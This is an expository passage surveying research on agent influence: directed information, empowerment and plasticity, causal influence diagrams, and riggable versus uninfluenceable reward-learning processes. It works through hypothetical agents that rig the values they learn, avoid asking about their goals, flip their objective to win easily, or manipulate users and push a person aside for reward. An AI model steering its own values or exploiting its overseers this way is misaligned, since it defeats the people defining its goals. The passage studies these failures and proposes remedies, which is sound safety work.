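Directed information compares two sequences that both start at the first step and have the same length. Abel and colleagues generalise it to any two stretches of time. For actions from step a to step b and observations from step c to step d, it is

I(A[a:b] → E[c:d]) = Σ I(A[a:min(b,t)] ; Eₜ | A[1:a−1], E[1:t−1])

with the sum running from the later of a and c up to d. Someone could use this to measure how much an agent's actions in its second week influenced its observations in the third. Conditioning on everything before step a prevents the measure from counting a correlation that an earlier action produced.

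Plasticity is the same quantity in the other direction, from observations to actions. It can be measured in one environment or taken as the highest value across a set of environments. An agent that always does the same thing has no plasticity. The short-sighted bandit player has none after it gives up on the risky arm, because nothing it sees will change what it does. An agent that learns a great deal but never acts on it would also have zero plasticity. To capture that kind of learning, Abel and colleagues suggest measuring the influence of observations on the agent's internal state.

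In this framework, an agent and an environment are the same kind of object, since each assigns probabilities to what comes next given a history. An agent's plasticity is therefore its environment's empowerment, and its empowerment is its environment's plasticity. If Alice and Bob play poker, Alice's influence on Bob's play is both her empowerment and his plasticity. This follows directly from the definitions, so a theorem about either quantity yields one about the other.

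The conservation law also limits their sum. Over the same n steps, empowerment and plasticity add up to a mutual information, which cannot exceed the entropy of either sequence:

empowerment + plasticity ≤ n · log₂ k

where k is the number of possible actions or the number of possible observations, whichever is smaller. (The paper prints this bound with one step too few. For a single step that would make the limit zero, but the light already carries 0.531 bits in one step.)

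Abel and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a lever and a light. The lever has no effect in the first room and full control in the last, and a coin flip decides whatever the lever does not. A slight variant makes the numbers easy to work out. Number the rooms from 0 to 10, and let the mouse set a switch to on or off at each step. In room i the light obeys the switch with probability i/10 and otherwise follows a coin flip. The table gives bits per step for two policies, one that sets the switch at random and one that copies the last state of the light:

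| Room | Empowerment of a mouse that chooses at random | Plasticity of a mouse that copies the light |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| 8 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 |

In room 0 the light is always news to the mouse, and in room 10 it only shows what the mouse has done.

The bound applies to the information that flows under the mouse's actual policy and does not limit empowerment in the original sense, which is a maximum over policies. A mouse in room 0 can respond to every coin flip and still have the option of walking to room 10. The bound also does not force a trade-off between plasticity and empowerment below the limit. A mouse that copies the light in room 10 has neither plasticity nor empowerment, and could gain either without losing the other.

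### Finding the most plastic policy

Lucas and Precup (2026), in *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*, show how to compute a policy that makes an agent's actions respond strongly to what it sees. They assume that the agent sees the state and knows the transition probabilities. The value of having taken action a in state s is

V(s, a) = max Σ p(s′ | s, a) · Σ π(a′ | s, a, s′) · [log₂ (π(a′ | s, a, s′) / q(a′ | s, a)) + γV(s′, a′)]

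The sums run over the next state s′ and the next action a′, and the maximum is over policies. The term q(a′ | s, a) is the probability of the next action without knowing the next state. Suppose the next state is a coin flip, and the agent does one thing after heads and another after tails. Each action then has probability 1 given the state that leads to it and 1/2 without knowing the state, so the logarithm is 1 bit.

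Lucas and Precup prove that applying this equation repeatedly leads to a single solution, and that some deterministic policy always achieves it. The solution is hard to compute because q depends on what the agent would do in every possible next state, so the algorithm has to choose all those actions together. With four actions and ten possible next states, there are more than a million combinations. Lucas and Precup reduce the work with a method for packing problems that discards inferior combinations early.

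The equation does not exactly maximise directed information, because it rewards the response to the newest state and discounts later steps, while directed information also counts delayed responses to older observations. Lucas and Precup found that policies with equal value could differ in total plasticity.

In one test, the agent could enter a room where it moved freely or a room where every action took it to a random square. It chose the random room, where there was nothing useful to learn, so high plasticity does not mean that an agent is learning anything useful.

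In another test, with two states and two actions, the algorithm found a policy with about 0.92 bits of plasticity and zero empowerment. The policy was deterministic, so its empowerment had to be zero.

### Why deterministic policies get zero

Under a deterministic policy, the earlier observations determine every action so far. Once those observations are known, the actions give no further information about the next one, so every term of the directed information from actions to observations is zero. In the two-step example, an agent that always takes action 1 observes 1 with probability 0.9, but would do so with probability 0.2 if it took action 0. The directed information is zero despite this large effect because the agent never varies its actions.

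This is why empowerment takes a maximum over policies. The maximizing policy is not a prediction of what the agent will do. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026), which measures how much influence a person has when a robot is also acting, uses this policy only to score the person's situation.

Abel and colleagues suggest that a system is an agent if and only if it has both plasticity and empowerment. If these are measured with the system's own policy held fixed, no deterministic program qualifies, even one that can land a spacecraft. Such a program can qualify if one instead takes a maximum over alternative policies, but the answer then depends on which alternatives one allows.

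### Correlation that looks like influence

Directed information can also overstate causal influence. Suppose an agent in Newcomb's problem is equally likely to take one box or two, the predictor is right 99% of the time, and the agent then sees what was in the opaque box. The contents have an entropy of 1 bit before the choice and about 0.08 bits given the choice, so the action carries about 0.92 bits of information about them. All of this counts as directed information from the action to the observation, although the action had no causal effect on the contents.

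If we intervene on the action, the probability of a full box stays at 0.5, so the action carries no information about the box. Klyubin and colleagues had this kind of intervention in mind when they described an agent with "free will", whose actions do not depend on the state of the system. Salge and colleagues define empowerment with P(e | do(a)), and warn that it can be estimated from recorded actions and observations only if a common cause can be ruled out. Replacing P(e | do(a)) with P(e | a) makes the formula measure causal and evidential influence together. The two versions agree in the dualistic model, where no hidden state affects the action.

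Both versions can miss the influence of a whole policy. Suppose the predictor knows only the probability p with which the agent takes one box. For any fixed p, the action is independent of the contents, so it carries no information about them and empowerment is zero. Yet changing p from 0 to 1 fills the box. Detecting this influence requires varying the policy itself. If a coin flip sets p to 0 or 1, and the predictor learns which, the policy carries 1 bit of information about the contents.

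### Directed information and interventions

Raginsky (2011), in *Directed Information and Pearl's Causal Calculus*, connects directed information to the theory of interventions that the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed. For two sets of variables S and T, he defines the directed information from T to S as the average of

log₂ [P(T | S) / P(T | do(S))]

This measures how far conditioning on S differs from intervening on it. Under policy A, someone who sees only that the agent took action 1 twice can be certain that the first observation was 1, since otherwise the agent would have switched, but someone who makes the agent take action 1 twice should assign that observation a probability of 0.9. Averaged over all possible actions, the gap is 0.6 bits, which is the flow from observations to actions in the earlier table.

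If the gap is zero, recorded data are enough to work out the effect of S on T. If the gap equals the entire mutual information, S has no effect on T, but T does not necessarily affect S either. When a hidden common cause produces both, as in Newcomb's problem, Raginsky's formula gives the full mutual information in each direction, although neither variable affects the other.

The remedy is to record the common cause, if possible. In the earlier example of the doctor, strong patients recover 80% of the time and weak ones 40%, with or without the drug. Suppose now that half the patients are strong, and that the doctor gives the drug to 80% of strong patients and 20% of weak ones. The records will show 72% recovery with the drug and 48% without it. Pearl's back-door formula instead compares patients of equal strength and then averages over the whole population:

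P(T | do(S)) = Σ P(T | S, z) · P(z)

where z is the patient's strength. This gives 60% recovery with or without the drug. Raginsky proves that the formula is correct exactly when the directed information from T to S, conditional on z, is zero, provided that S does not affect z.

*An Information Theoretic Measure of Judea Pearl's Identifiability and Causal Influence* (2013) calls this connection loose because Raginsky's rules are less general than Pearl's and do not use Pearl's graphical test for independence. It proposes a different measure built directly on Pearl's rules.

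### What an agent gains by influencing something

When influence is measured in bits, one bit of influence over the colour of a lamp counts the same as one bit over whether a bridge stands. Predicting what an agent will try to influence also requires knowing what it gains. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) studies this with causal influence diagrams, which are causal graphs with a node for the agent's decision and one or more nodes for its utility. Arrows into the decision show what the agent observes before it chooses.

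A variable has value of control if the agent could do better by setting it freely. This covers many things that the agent cannot affect. A system that recommends posts and earns a reward for clicks might do better if users had started out with different opinions, but it cannot change the past. An instrumental control incentive requires both that the agent can influence the variable and that this influence matters to its utility. For a decision d and a variable X, the condition is that, for every optimal policy,

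E[U with X as it would be under d] ≠ E[U]

Everything else on the left stays as it is under the optimal policy, so the comparison isolates the effect that the decision has through X.

Suppose an ordinary post leaves a user calm and a provocative post makes the user angry, with these chances of a click:

| | Calm user | Angry user |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary post | 30% | 25% |
| Provocative post | 20% | 50% |

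The best policy is to show the provocative post, which gets a click 50% of the time. If that post left the user as calm as an ordinary post would, it would get a click 20% of the time, so the system gains from making the user angry.

Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows a control incentive on X if and only if it contains a path of arrows from the decision through X to the utility. In the example, the path runs from the post through the user's mood to the click. They propose to remove this path by rewarding the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions. The system would then choose the ordinary post, which has a predicted 30% chance of a click.

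Removing the incentive does not remove the influence. If calm users clicked on provocative posts 35% of the time, the redesigned system would still show them and still make people angry, even though that anger would not improve its results. The model must also predict what the original user would click, so the incentive can return if its training data reflect users whom earlier posts had already changed.

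The test needs only the graph's arrows, not the probabilities, so designers can apply it before they know how strong any effect is. For the same reason, it cannot show how strong an incentive is, or whether a possible incentive exists under the actual probabilities. It assumes that the designers have drawn the graph correctly, and it covers a single decision, though that decision can be the choice of a whole policy. It also does not establish what an agent intends. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) defines intention by the reasons for which an agent chose its policy, and finds that an agent can bring about an outcome intentionally only if the graph contains the same kind of path.

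These diagrams leave out evidential influence, because a hidden state can affect the decision only through something the agent observes. In Newcomb's problem, no path leads from the choice of boxes to their contents, so the agent has no incentive to control the contents. If the decision is the choice of a policy, and the predictor reads that policy before filling the box, a path leads from the policy through the contents to the money, and the test allows a control incentive.

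## When does influence on observations become influence on the values learned?

The recommender system could gain clicks by making users angry, but it could not change its reward function. When an agent has to learn its reward function from its observations, its policy may affect which reward function it learns, because the policy affects what it observes.

### Learning a reward function while acting

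Designers often cannot write down exactly what they want. According to Armstrong and colleagues, a designer usually writes a simple reward function, finds that the agent scores highly by doing something unintended, adds more requirements and tries again. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that this difficulty grows as AI systems take on more complex tasks. Designers can instead have the agent infer the reward function from what people do or say.

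If an agent finishes learning before it starts to act, its actions cannot affect the data it learns from. But some tasks require it to learn while acting. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help a player build a house in a game based on Minecraft. The assistant does not know which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses the player has in mind, so it has to work out the plan while building. In one case it built the walls too tall. When the player broke one of the excess blocks, the assistant inferred the right height and broke the rest.

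In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, Armstrong (2015) argues that learning values "on the job" differs from learning facts because the agent already has some values while it learns. If it can predict the answer to a question about its values, it may avoid asking, or ask someone who will give the answer it currently prefers.

Armstrong and colleagues define a reward function, R, as a rule that gives every complete history a number, like the utility function u used earlier. A learning process, ρ, assigns probabilities to reward functions after each complete history, written P(R | h, ρ). This definition covers any rule at all, including bad ones. The agent then chooses the policy with the highest value of

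V(π) = Σ P(h | π, ξ) · Σ P(R | h, ρ) · R(h)

where the first sum is over complete histories and the second over reward functions. The history appears twice in the last part of the formula, because it determines both what happened and which reward function scores it.

### Two causal graphs

Suppose someone tells an agent to maximise the reward function that was written in an envelope an hour ago. The agent can open the envelope, ask someone about it or leave it alone, so its policy affects how much it learns. But it cannot change what was written an hour ago. If it is instead told to maximise whatever reward function is in the envelope an hour from now, it can write one itself. Armstrong and colleagues use this example to show how a small change of wording can give an agent control over what it is supposed to learn.

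The agent's policy influences its observations in both cases. This becomes a problem when the learned reward function depends on the history itself rather than on a fact that the history reveals.

In the causal graph for a general learning process, arrows run from the environment to every observation, from the policy to every action, and from the complete history to the reward function. So a path runs from the policy through the actions and the history to the reward function.

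In the graph for learning about a fact, the arrow to the reward function comes from the environment instead. The policy still affects the history, and the final reward depends on both the history and the reward function, but no path leads from the policy to the reward function. The agent cannot see the environment directly, so it uses the history to infer which reward function is correct. Its beliefs about the reward function therefore depend on the history, although the reward function itself does not.

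When an agent learns by asking a person, it can influence the answer through its own actions, as a comment on *why we want unbiased learning processes* points out. The two graphs are easy to confuse in this case because the answer looks like a fact that the agent merely discovers.

### Uninfluenceable and unriggable processes

Let η be a rule that gives the probability of each reward function in each environment, P(R | η, μ). A learning process is uninfluenceable, for a prior ξ over environments, if there is some η such that for every reward function R and every complete history h

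P(R | h, ρ) = Σ P(R | η, μ) · P(μ | h, ξ)

with the sum over environments. In other words, the agent updates its beliefs about the environment and reads off what those beliefs imply about the reward function.

The other definition concerns averages. After a complete history, the average reward function is

R̄(h) = Σ P(R | h, ρ) · R

A weighted average of reward functions is itself a reward function, which gives each history the weighted average of their scores. A learning process is unriggable if, starting from any partial history hₜ, the expected value

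Σ P(h | hₜ, π, ξ) · R̄(h)

is the same for every policy π. Otherwise it is riggable, and the agent can push what it learns in a direction of its choosing.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. To prove this, take the probability that the process will end up giving to R, averaged over the histories that might follow hₜ, and substitute the definition of uninfluenceable:

Σ P(h | hₜ, π, ξ) · P(R | h, ρ)

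= Σ P(h | hₜ, π, ξ) · Σ P(R | η, μ) · P(μ | h, ξ)

= Σ P(R | η, μ) · P(μ | hₜ, ξ)

The last step sums over histories first. The agent's beliefs about the environment are a martingale, so its expected future belief in μ equals its present belief under any policy. The last line does not contain π, so no policy can change the expected probability of any reward function. The expected average reward function is therefore the same for every policy.

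The terms "uninfluenceable" and "unriggable" are easy to confuse. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) calls a process uninfluenceable if its expected output is the same whatever the agent does, which is closer to what Armstrong and colleagues call unriggable. The methods the paper proposes are also uninfluenceable in the stricter sense.

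### A child asks a parent

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a child who wants to know which career to value. The child can ask either its mother or its father, and the parent will answer "banker" or "doctor". The child then becomes certain of the reward function R_B if the answer was "banker", or R_D if it was "doctor". Banking is the easier career to do well in, so R_B gives a reward of 10 and R_D a reward of 1, whichever parent the child asks.

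There are four possible environments, one for each pair of answers. The learning process stays the same throughout, but its classification depends on the child's prior over these environments:

| What the child believes | Chance of "banker" from mother | Chance of "banker" from father | Learning process |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 0.5 | 0.5 | Uninfluenceable |
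| All four pairs of answers are equally likely | 0.5 | 0.5 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

Suppose the parents agree, and η assigns R_B to the environment where both say "banker" and R_D to the one where both say "doctor". The child can learn from either parent's answer which environment it is in, and so which reward function is correct. Its choice of which parent to ask therefore doesn't affect which reward function it learns.

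This rules out causal influence on the reward function, but evidential influence is still possible. Suppose 70% of children whose parents favour banking ask their mother, and 70% of those whose parents favour medicine ask their father. A child that conditions on its own choice then assigns probability 0.7 to hearing "banker" if it asks its mother and 0.3 if it asks its father. An evidential agent would ask its mother, expecting a reward of 7.3 instead of 3.7, although asking has no effect on what either parent wants. The proof above does not cover this child because the proof assumes that the policy provides no evidence about the environment.

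**The answers are independent.** Each parent is equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor", so the expected average reward function is ½R_B + ½R_D whichever parent the child asks. The process is therefore unriggable.

To show that it is influenceable, we suppose some suitable η exists and consider the environment where the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor".

1. If the child asks its mother and hears "banker", this environment and the one where both say "banker" are equally likely. The child is certain of R_B, so the average of the probabilities that η gives to R_B in the two environments must be 1. Neither can be more than 1, so both must equal 1.
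2. If the child asks its father and hears "doctor", this environment and the one where both say "doctor" are equally likely. By the same reasoning, η must give R_D a probability of 1 in both.
3. So η would have to give both R_B and R_D a probability of 1 in the same environment, which is impossible.

When the parents disagree, the child's choice of parent determines which career it comes to value, so no fact about the environment can determine this. However, the child cannot tell in advance which choice leads to which career.

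*Reward function learning* describes a similar case in which this matters more. A robot can ask an adult or an infant whether it should cook or wash, and the infant answers at random. The adult is also equally likely to give either answer, so a robot that adopts the first answer it hears has an unriggable learning process. But it can still replace the adult's wishes with a random choice by asking the infant.

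The child knows that it will value banking if it asks its mother and medicine if it asks its father. The expected reward is 10 in one case and 1 in the other. Because the child knows both answers in advance, it learns nothing by asking, and it chooses its values when it chooses whom to ask.

These three priors illustrate a general rule. The chance of hearing "banker" from the mother is the chance that both parents would say it plus the chance that only she would. For the father, the second part is the chance that only he would. The process is therefore unriggable exactly when these two kinds of disagreement are equally likely, and uninfluenceable exactly when the parents cannot disagree.

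Like the martingale property, these classifications hold from the agent's point of view. A child might be sure that its parents agree when they don't. An onlooker who knew both answers would see that the child's choice of which parent to ask decided its career, but the child could not exploit this.

### From unriggable to uninfluenceable

Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. If a process ρ is unriggable for a prior ξ, then there is another process ρ′, with a prior ξ′ over a possibly larger set of environments, such that

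- ξ′ gives every observation the same probability as ξ does, after every history and action
- ρ′ has the same average reward function as ρ after every complete history
- ρ′ is uninfluenceable for ξ′.

The agent's expected reward depends on the learning process only through the average reward function, so ρ and ρ′ have the same optimal policies.

The larger set can always consist of all deterministic environments, each of which fixes the observations that would follow any sequence of actions. There are usually many more of these environments than histories. With two actions, two observations and two steps, for example, there are 64 deterministic environments and only 16 complete histories. This leaves a lot of freedom to choose a reward function for each environment so that the averages have the required values.

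In the parents example with independent answers, the original four environments are enough. The construction starts with the child's average reward function before it asks anyone, ½R_B + ½R_D. Hearing "banker" would change this to R_B, a shift of ½R_B − ½R_D. Hearing "doctor" would shift it by the same amount in the other direction. The reward function for each environment is the starting average plus the shifts for both parents' answers, even though the child will hear only one:

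| Environment | Constructed reward function | Reward in the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both say "banker" | 3/2 R_B − 1/2 R_D | 14.5 |
| They disagree (either way) | 1/2 R_B + 1/2 R_D | 5.5 |
| Both say "doctor" | 3/2 R_D − 1/2 R_B | −3.5 |

To check this, suppose the mother says "banker". The father is equally likely to agree or disagree, so the average reward function is

½(3/2 R_B − 1/2 R_D) + ½(1/2 R_B + 1/2 R_D) = R_B

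In numbers, this is (14.5 + 5.5) / 2 = 10. If she says "doctor", the average is (5.5 − 3.5) / 2 = 1, which is the reward from R_D. The father's answer contributes nothing on average because the two possible shifts are equal and opposite, and equally likely. In general, a process is unriggable only if the expected shift from every action is zero. The construction works because it meets this condition.

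The result does not contradict the earlier proof that the original process is influenceable. A child that hears "banker" is certain of R_B under the original process, but under the new one the child gives probability 1/2 to each of two other reward functions whose average is R_B. The earlier proof relied on probabilities never exceeding 1, whereas the weight on R_B in a constructed reward function can be 3/2.

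The solution is not unique. Armstrong and colleagues point out that one could equally assign 2R_B to the environment where both say "banker", 2R_D to the one where both say "doctor", and zero to the two where they disagree. After "banker", the average is again R_B.

This example also has a much simpler substitute. In *why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable*, a ghost has an opinion about the child's career and possesses whichever parent the child asks. The answer now reveals a fact, what the ghost wants, so the process is uninfluenceable with the ordinary reward functions R_B and R_D. The child still has a 50% chance of hearing "banker" from either parent. Parents who had agreed on an answer beforehand would have the same effect as the ghost. A child that can ask only one parent will therefore never find out whether its process is influenceable, because its chances of hearing each answer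 are the same whether the parents always agree or answer independently.

### What the theorem does not guarantee

The theorem is about a substitute for the original process, so it does not show that the original process learns a fact, or that anyone would want an agent to learn what the substitute learns. For instance, the reward function 3/2 R_B − 1/2 R_D penalises success as a doctor, although neither parent has said that being a doctor is bad.

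The substitute may also need environments that the agent knows to be impossible. Suppose both parents write down their answers before the child chooses between them. The chosen parent's answer determines the child's reward function, but the child then sees both answers. If the mother wrote "banker" and the father "doctor", the child knows exactly which environment it is in, but its average reward function is R_B if it chose its mother and R_D if it chose its father. No assignment of reward functions to the four environments can produce both results.

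Armstrong and colleagues solve this by adding twelve impossible environments, in which the child's choice changes what the parents have already written. Each of the sixteen environments gets a probability of 1/16, and the impossible ones balance so that every observation keeps its original probability. The dualistic model of Newcomb's problem has a similar flaw, because it makes the contents of the box depend on the agent's choice.

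New information can break unriggability, too. Suppose the child with independent parents finds its mother's diary before asking anyone, and now thinks she is 80% likely to say "banker". The father is still 50% likely to say it, so the process has become riggable. If the child could have found the diary during the interaction, the process was never unriggable, because the definition applies from every partial history. *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* argues that processes which are unriggable but influenceable usually depend on a coincidence like the parents' initially equal chances of saying "banker". The ghost's diary would not make the process riggable, since it would change the chance of "banker" by the same amount for both parents.

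An unriggable process can even give an agent a reason to avoid learning. In an example Armstrong adapts from a comedy sketch, an agent is unsure whether it should value cakes or deaths. It can produce three of one (the easy kind) or one of the other (the hard kind), and it will find out which is which before it acts. If it asks about its values, it expects a reliable source to reply that it should value the hard kind. It would then produce one of those, for a utility of 1. It chooses not to ask, because it will then stay evenly split and produce three of the easy kind, for an expected utility of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5.

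Asking would leave the expected probability of each value at 1/2, so this process meets the definition of unriggable. But asking changes the connection between the values and the facts. If the agent already knew that cakes were easy, it could predict that asking would lead it to value deaths. Armstrong therefore proposed that an agent's expected values should stay the same given any further fact it might know, but warned that this requirement may be too strong to be useful.

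The theorem also provides an uninfluenceable substitute for this process. Under the same construction, the correct value is the kind that would be hard to produce if the agent asked, and the agent must believe that asking might change which kind is hard to produce. The substitute has the same optimal policies as the original, so this agent does not ask either, even though its values now depend on a fact outside its control.

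An uninfluenceable process also doesn't have to lead to good values. *Reward function learning* gives three examples of such processes: never changing one's mind, finding out what the adult wants and doing the opposite, and always following the infant.

### Whether there is a fact to learn

One way to make a learning process uninfluenceable is to assume that people's goals are already fixed. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) models a human and a robot that share a reward function with fixed parameters, which only the human knows. *AssistanceZero* uses the same approach, with the house plan as the hidden parameter. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that this removes the incentive for deception, because the assistant's performance depends on the true goal and not on the feedback it receives. The assistant would gain nothing by fooling the player into approving the wrong house.

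This works only if the agent interprets people correctly. The agent never observes the true reward function, so it cannot learn from experience how that function relates to people's behaviour. As Everitt and colleagues explain, the designer has to specify how likely each piece of data would be under each possible reward function, and the agent's conclusions are very sensitive to this choice. *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* similarly argues that preferences are not simply facts about the universe, and that an agent needs extra assumptions to infer them from what people do.

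Commenters on *uninfluenceable agents* disagree about whether the relevant facts exist. One suggests that people do not yet have detailed values about the long-term future and will form them only through long reflection. If so, the agent may have nothing to discover at the outset. Another replies that these values are already implicit in the algorithm a person's brain runs, since otherwise the person would have no reason to care where the reflection led. The first commenter accepts that narrower values, such as wanting to have a nice time now or to stay in control of one's AI systems, may well exist from the start.

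A designer could avoid this dispute by choosing a fact that certainly exists, such as what the owner said yesterday. The process would then be uninfluenceable, but the agent would ignore anything the owner said today.

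## What does an agent do when it can influence what it learns to value, and can this be prevented?

An agent that can influence what it learns to value may steer towards the reward function that is easiest to satisfy, even when doing so is worse according to every reward function it is considering. This follows from the objective introduced earlier, V(π), which scores each complete history with the reward functions the agent will believe in by the end of that history. If u(h) is that score, the agent is an ordinary expected-utility maximiser with utility function u, so the fault lies in the learning process rather than in how well the agent pursues its objective. Armstrong and colleagues point out that u alone is not enough to determine whether the learning process is riggable, since an agent with a fixed goal could have the same u.

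### Losing for certain

Take the child who knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", and suppose that asking the mother now costs 1 whichever career is right:

| | Ask mother | Ask father |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score if banking is right | 9 | 10 |
| Score if medicine is right | 0 | 1 |

The child asks its mother because it will then value banking and score 9, whereas asking its father would make it value medicine and score 1. Yet in both rows, asking the father is better by 1 than asking the mother.

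Armstrong and colleagues say that a policy π′ sacrifices reward with certainty to a policy π if, on every reward function the process could learn, every possible outcome of π scores higher than every possible outcome of π′. Not every riggable process leads to such a sacrifice. If asking the mother had no penalty, for example, the child would lose nothing by it. But they prove that a relabelling can turn any riggable process into one that does. A relabelling swaps each reward function for another and preserves mixtures, so a half-and-half mixture of two functions becomes a half-and-half mixture of their replacements.

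For the child, this relabelling works:

| | Ask mother | Ask father |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replacement for the banker function | 1 | 2 |
| Replacement for the doctor function | −1 | 0 |

Asking the mother now yields 1 and asking the father yields 0, so the child asks its mother, although both reward functions favour the father by 1. The same construction works for any riggable process. After some history, two actions lead to different expected reward functions, and some relabelling always makes the gain from steering larger than a fixed penalty for the action that steers.

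The reverse is nearly true. Suppose that no policy can change the expected probability p(R) of any reward function, and that every outcome of π beats every outcome of π′ on every R. For each R, pick a number g(R) that lies between the two sets of outcomes. Then

V(π) > Σ p(R) · g(R) > V(π′)

so the agent will not choose π′. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a process is riggable if and only if some relabelling makes the best policy sacrifice reward with certainty. Unriggability, however, keeps only the average reward function constant, not each probability. With two reward functions the one implies the other. With four it may not, and then the theorem can fail. Suppose an agent takes action 1 or 2 and then sees a fair coin land:

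| Learned after | Score of 1, heads | Score of 1, tails | Score of 2, heads | Score of 2, tails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, heads | 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, tails | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, heads | 3 | 3 | 2 | −2 |
| 2, tails | 3 | 3 | −2 | 2 |

The first two functions have the same average as the last two, so the process is unriggable. The agent expects a reward of 1 from action 1 and 2 from action 2, so it takes action 2, even though action 1 scores higher under all four functions however the coin lands. The theorem holds if no two different mixtures of the reward functions are equal, which is true in the child's case.

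### Choosing to lose at chess

An unriggable process can go wrong without any certain loss. In another of Armstrong and colleagues' examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent will play white or black at chess, and the agent is meant to value a win for its own side. Before the toss, it can press a switch that swaps the two goals but not the sides, so that it will value a win for its opponent. Whether or not it presses the switch, it has a 50% chance of ending up with the goal that white wins, so the process is unriggable.

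The agent presses the switch because playing to lose is worth nearly 1, while playing to win is worth about 0.5 if it normally wins half its games. The guarantee against certain losses doesn't prevent this, because the two goals are opposites and no action can be worse for both. As with the agent that had to value cakes or deaths, the average goal stays the same while its connection with the facts reverses.

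### Learning what would have been written

Armstrong and colleagues' remedy is to have the agent learn from what would have happened under a fixed default policy. The agent in the earlier example could write its own reward function because its instructions referred to whatever an envelope would contain in an hour. If its instructions referred instead to what the envelope would have contained in an hour had nobody turned the agent on, the agent could still put its own message in the envelope, but that message would be no evidence about what people would have written without the agent.

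For any learning process ρ and default policy π₀, the new rule is

P(R | η, μ) = Σ P(h | π₀, μ) · P(R | h, ρ)

with the sum over complete histories. In each environment, one imagines the agent following π₀ and reads off what ρ would have concluded. The agent's real policy does not appear in the formula, so the new process is uninfluenceable.

A purely algebraic repair can also make the process unriggable, by adding a correction after each action that restores the expected reward function to what it would have been under the default. But this can produce goals that nobody proposed. Suppose that one action makes the agent value R, and another makes it value either R or R′, depending on a coin flip. If the first action is the default, the correction changes the two possible results of the coin flip to 3/2 R − 1/2 R′ and 1/2 R + 1/2 R′.

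### The two kinds of agent in a gridworld

Armstrong and colleagues compared the original process with its counterfactual version on a four-by-three grid. From the agent's starting point, the father is one square west, the mother two squares east, the money one square north and the stethoscope one square south. The banker function gives 10 for reaching the money, the doctor function gives 1 for reaching the stethoscope, and both subtract 0.1 per move. The first parent the agent visits determines which function it adopts. If it visits neither, it weights the two functions equally.

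The default policy was to walk east to the mother, so the counterfactual agent treats her answer as correct whether or not it hears it. Both agents learned by Q-learning, with 1,000 runs for each set-up. The "true" score below judges the standard agent by the mother's answer:

| What the agent believes | Standard agent | Its own estimate | Its true score | Counterfactual agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
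| Mother will say "banker", father "doctor" | Visits mother, takes money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say "doctor" | Takes money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four pairs of answers equally likely | Visits father, obeys him | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Parents agree, either answer equally likely | Visits father, obeys him | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the standard agent knows what its mother will say, but its reward function changes only when it hears her say it, so it walks four extra squares to hear an answer it already knows. In the second case, it avoids asking for the same reason. An answer would commit it to medicine, but half the weight in its reward function stays on banking if it doesn't ask. In the third case, it asks the nearer parent and ends up with the wrong goal whenever the parents disagree.

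These scores depend on the decision to treat the mother as right. If the default had been to visit the father, the standard agent's score in the first row would have been −0.5 instead of 9.5, and its true score in the third row would have been 5.2. The experiment shows that the counterfactual agent neither asks needlessly nor avoids asking, but not that the designers picked the right parent.

### Leaving one kind of effect out of the calculation

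The same device can protect an event instead of a reward function. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) gives the example of a robot that hands out wristbands to adults at the door of a concert and later serves drinks at the bar. The robot gains 1 for serving a guest with a wristband and loses 1 for serving a guest without one. It also loses 1 if it asks for identification, or if a human who checks 1% of guests finds that it made a mistake. Half the guests are adults, and a guest's looks correctly indicate whether they are an adult two-thirds of the time.

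If the robot gives wristbands only to guests who look like adults, its expected reward is about 0.50 per guest. If it gives one to everybody, its expected reward is 0.99, because it is rewarded for serving guests who have wristbands. To stop this, Armstrong and O'Rourke make the drink reward depend on whether the guest would have had a wristband if the robot had always checked identification. Handing out a wristband then no longer changes the reward for serving a drink, and the robot gives wristbands and drinks only to guests it believes are adults.

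Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, generalise this. They divide the world into ordinary features and "delicate" ones, Z, for which designers cannot easily write a good reward and which an agent could easily exploit. A path-specific objective values an action a by

E[U with Z as it would be under a default action]

and lets a have its real effects on everything else. This cuts the paths in the causal influence diagram that run from the action through Z to the reward, so the agent has no incentive to control Z. Armstrong and colleagues' counterfactual process is the special case in which Z is the reward function. Designers can set Z by simulating a trusted policy, by forecasting how it usually changes, or by freezing it at its present value.

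In one of the paper's tests, an agent wants to reach an ice-cream before it melts. Taking the long path earns 1. The short path earns 10, but a person blocks it, and the agent can push that person into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and collects 10. An agent that calculates as if the person will stay on the path sees no value in pushing and takes the long way. But if one of its random actions knocks the person into the river, it then uses the short path. This objective removes the agent's incentive to push the person but gives it no reason to rescue them.

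Removing the agent's motive to influence Z is enough only if its unintended effects on Z are mostly harmless. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in a simulation of a recommender system whose users grew more interested in whatever it showed them. The new objective slowed the change in users' tastes without meaningfully reducing accuracy, but even random recommendations changed their tastes somewhat.

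*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) explains that one can always make an agent indifferent to some part of the world by editing the model it plans with. In the extreme, deleting all its rewards makes it indifferent to everything. But it is difficult to choose an edit that leaves the agent useful.

### What a default policy costs

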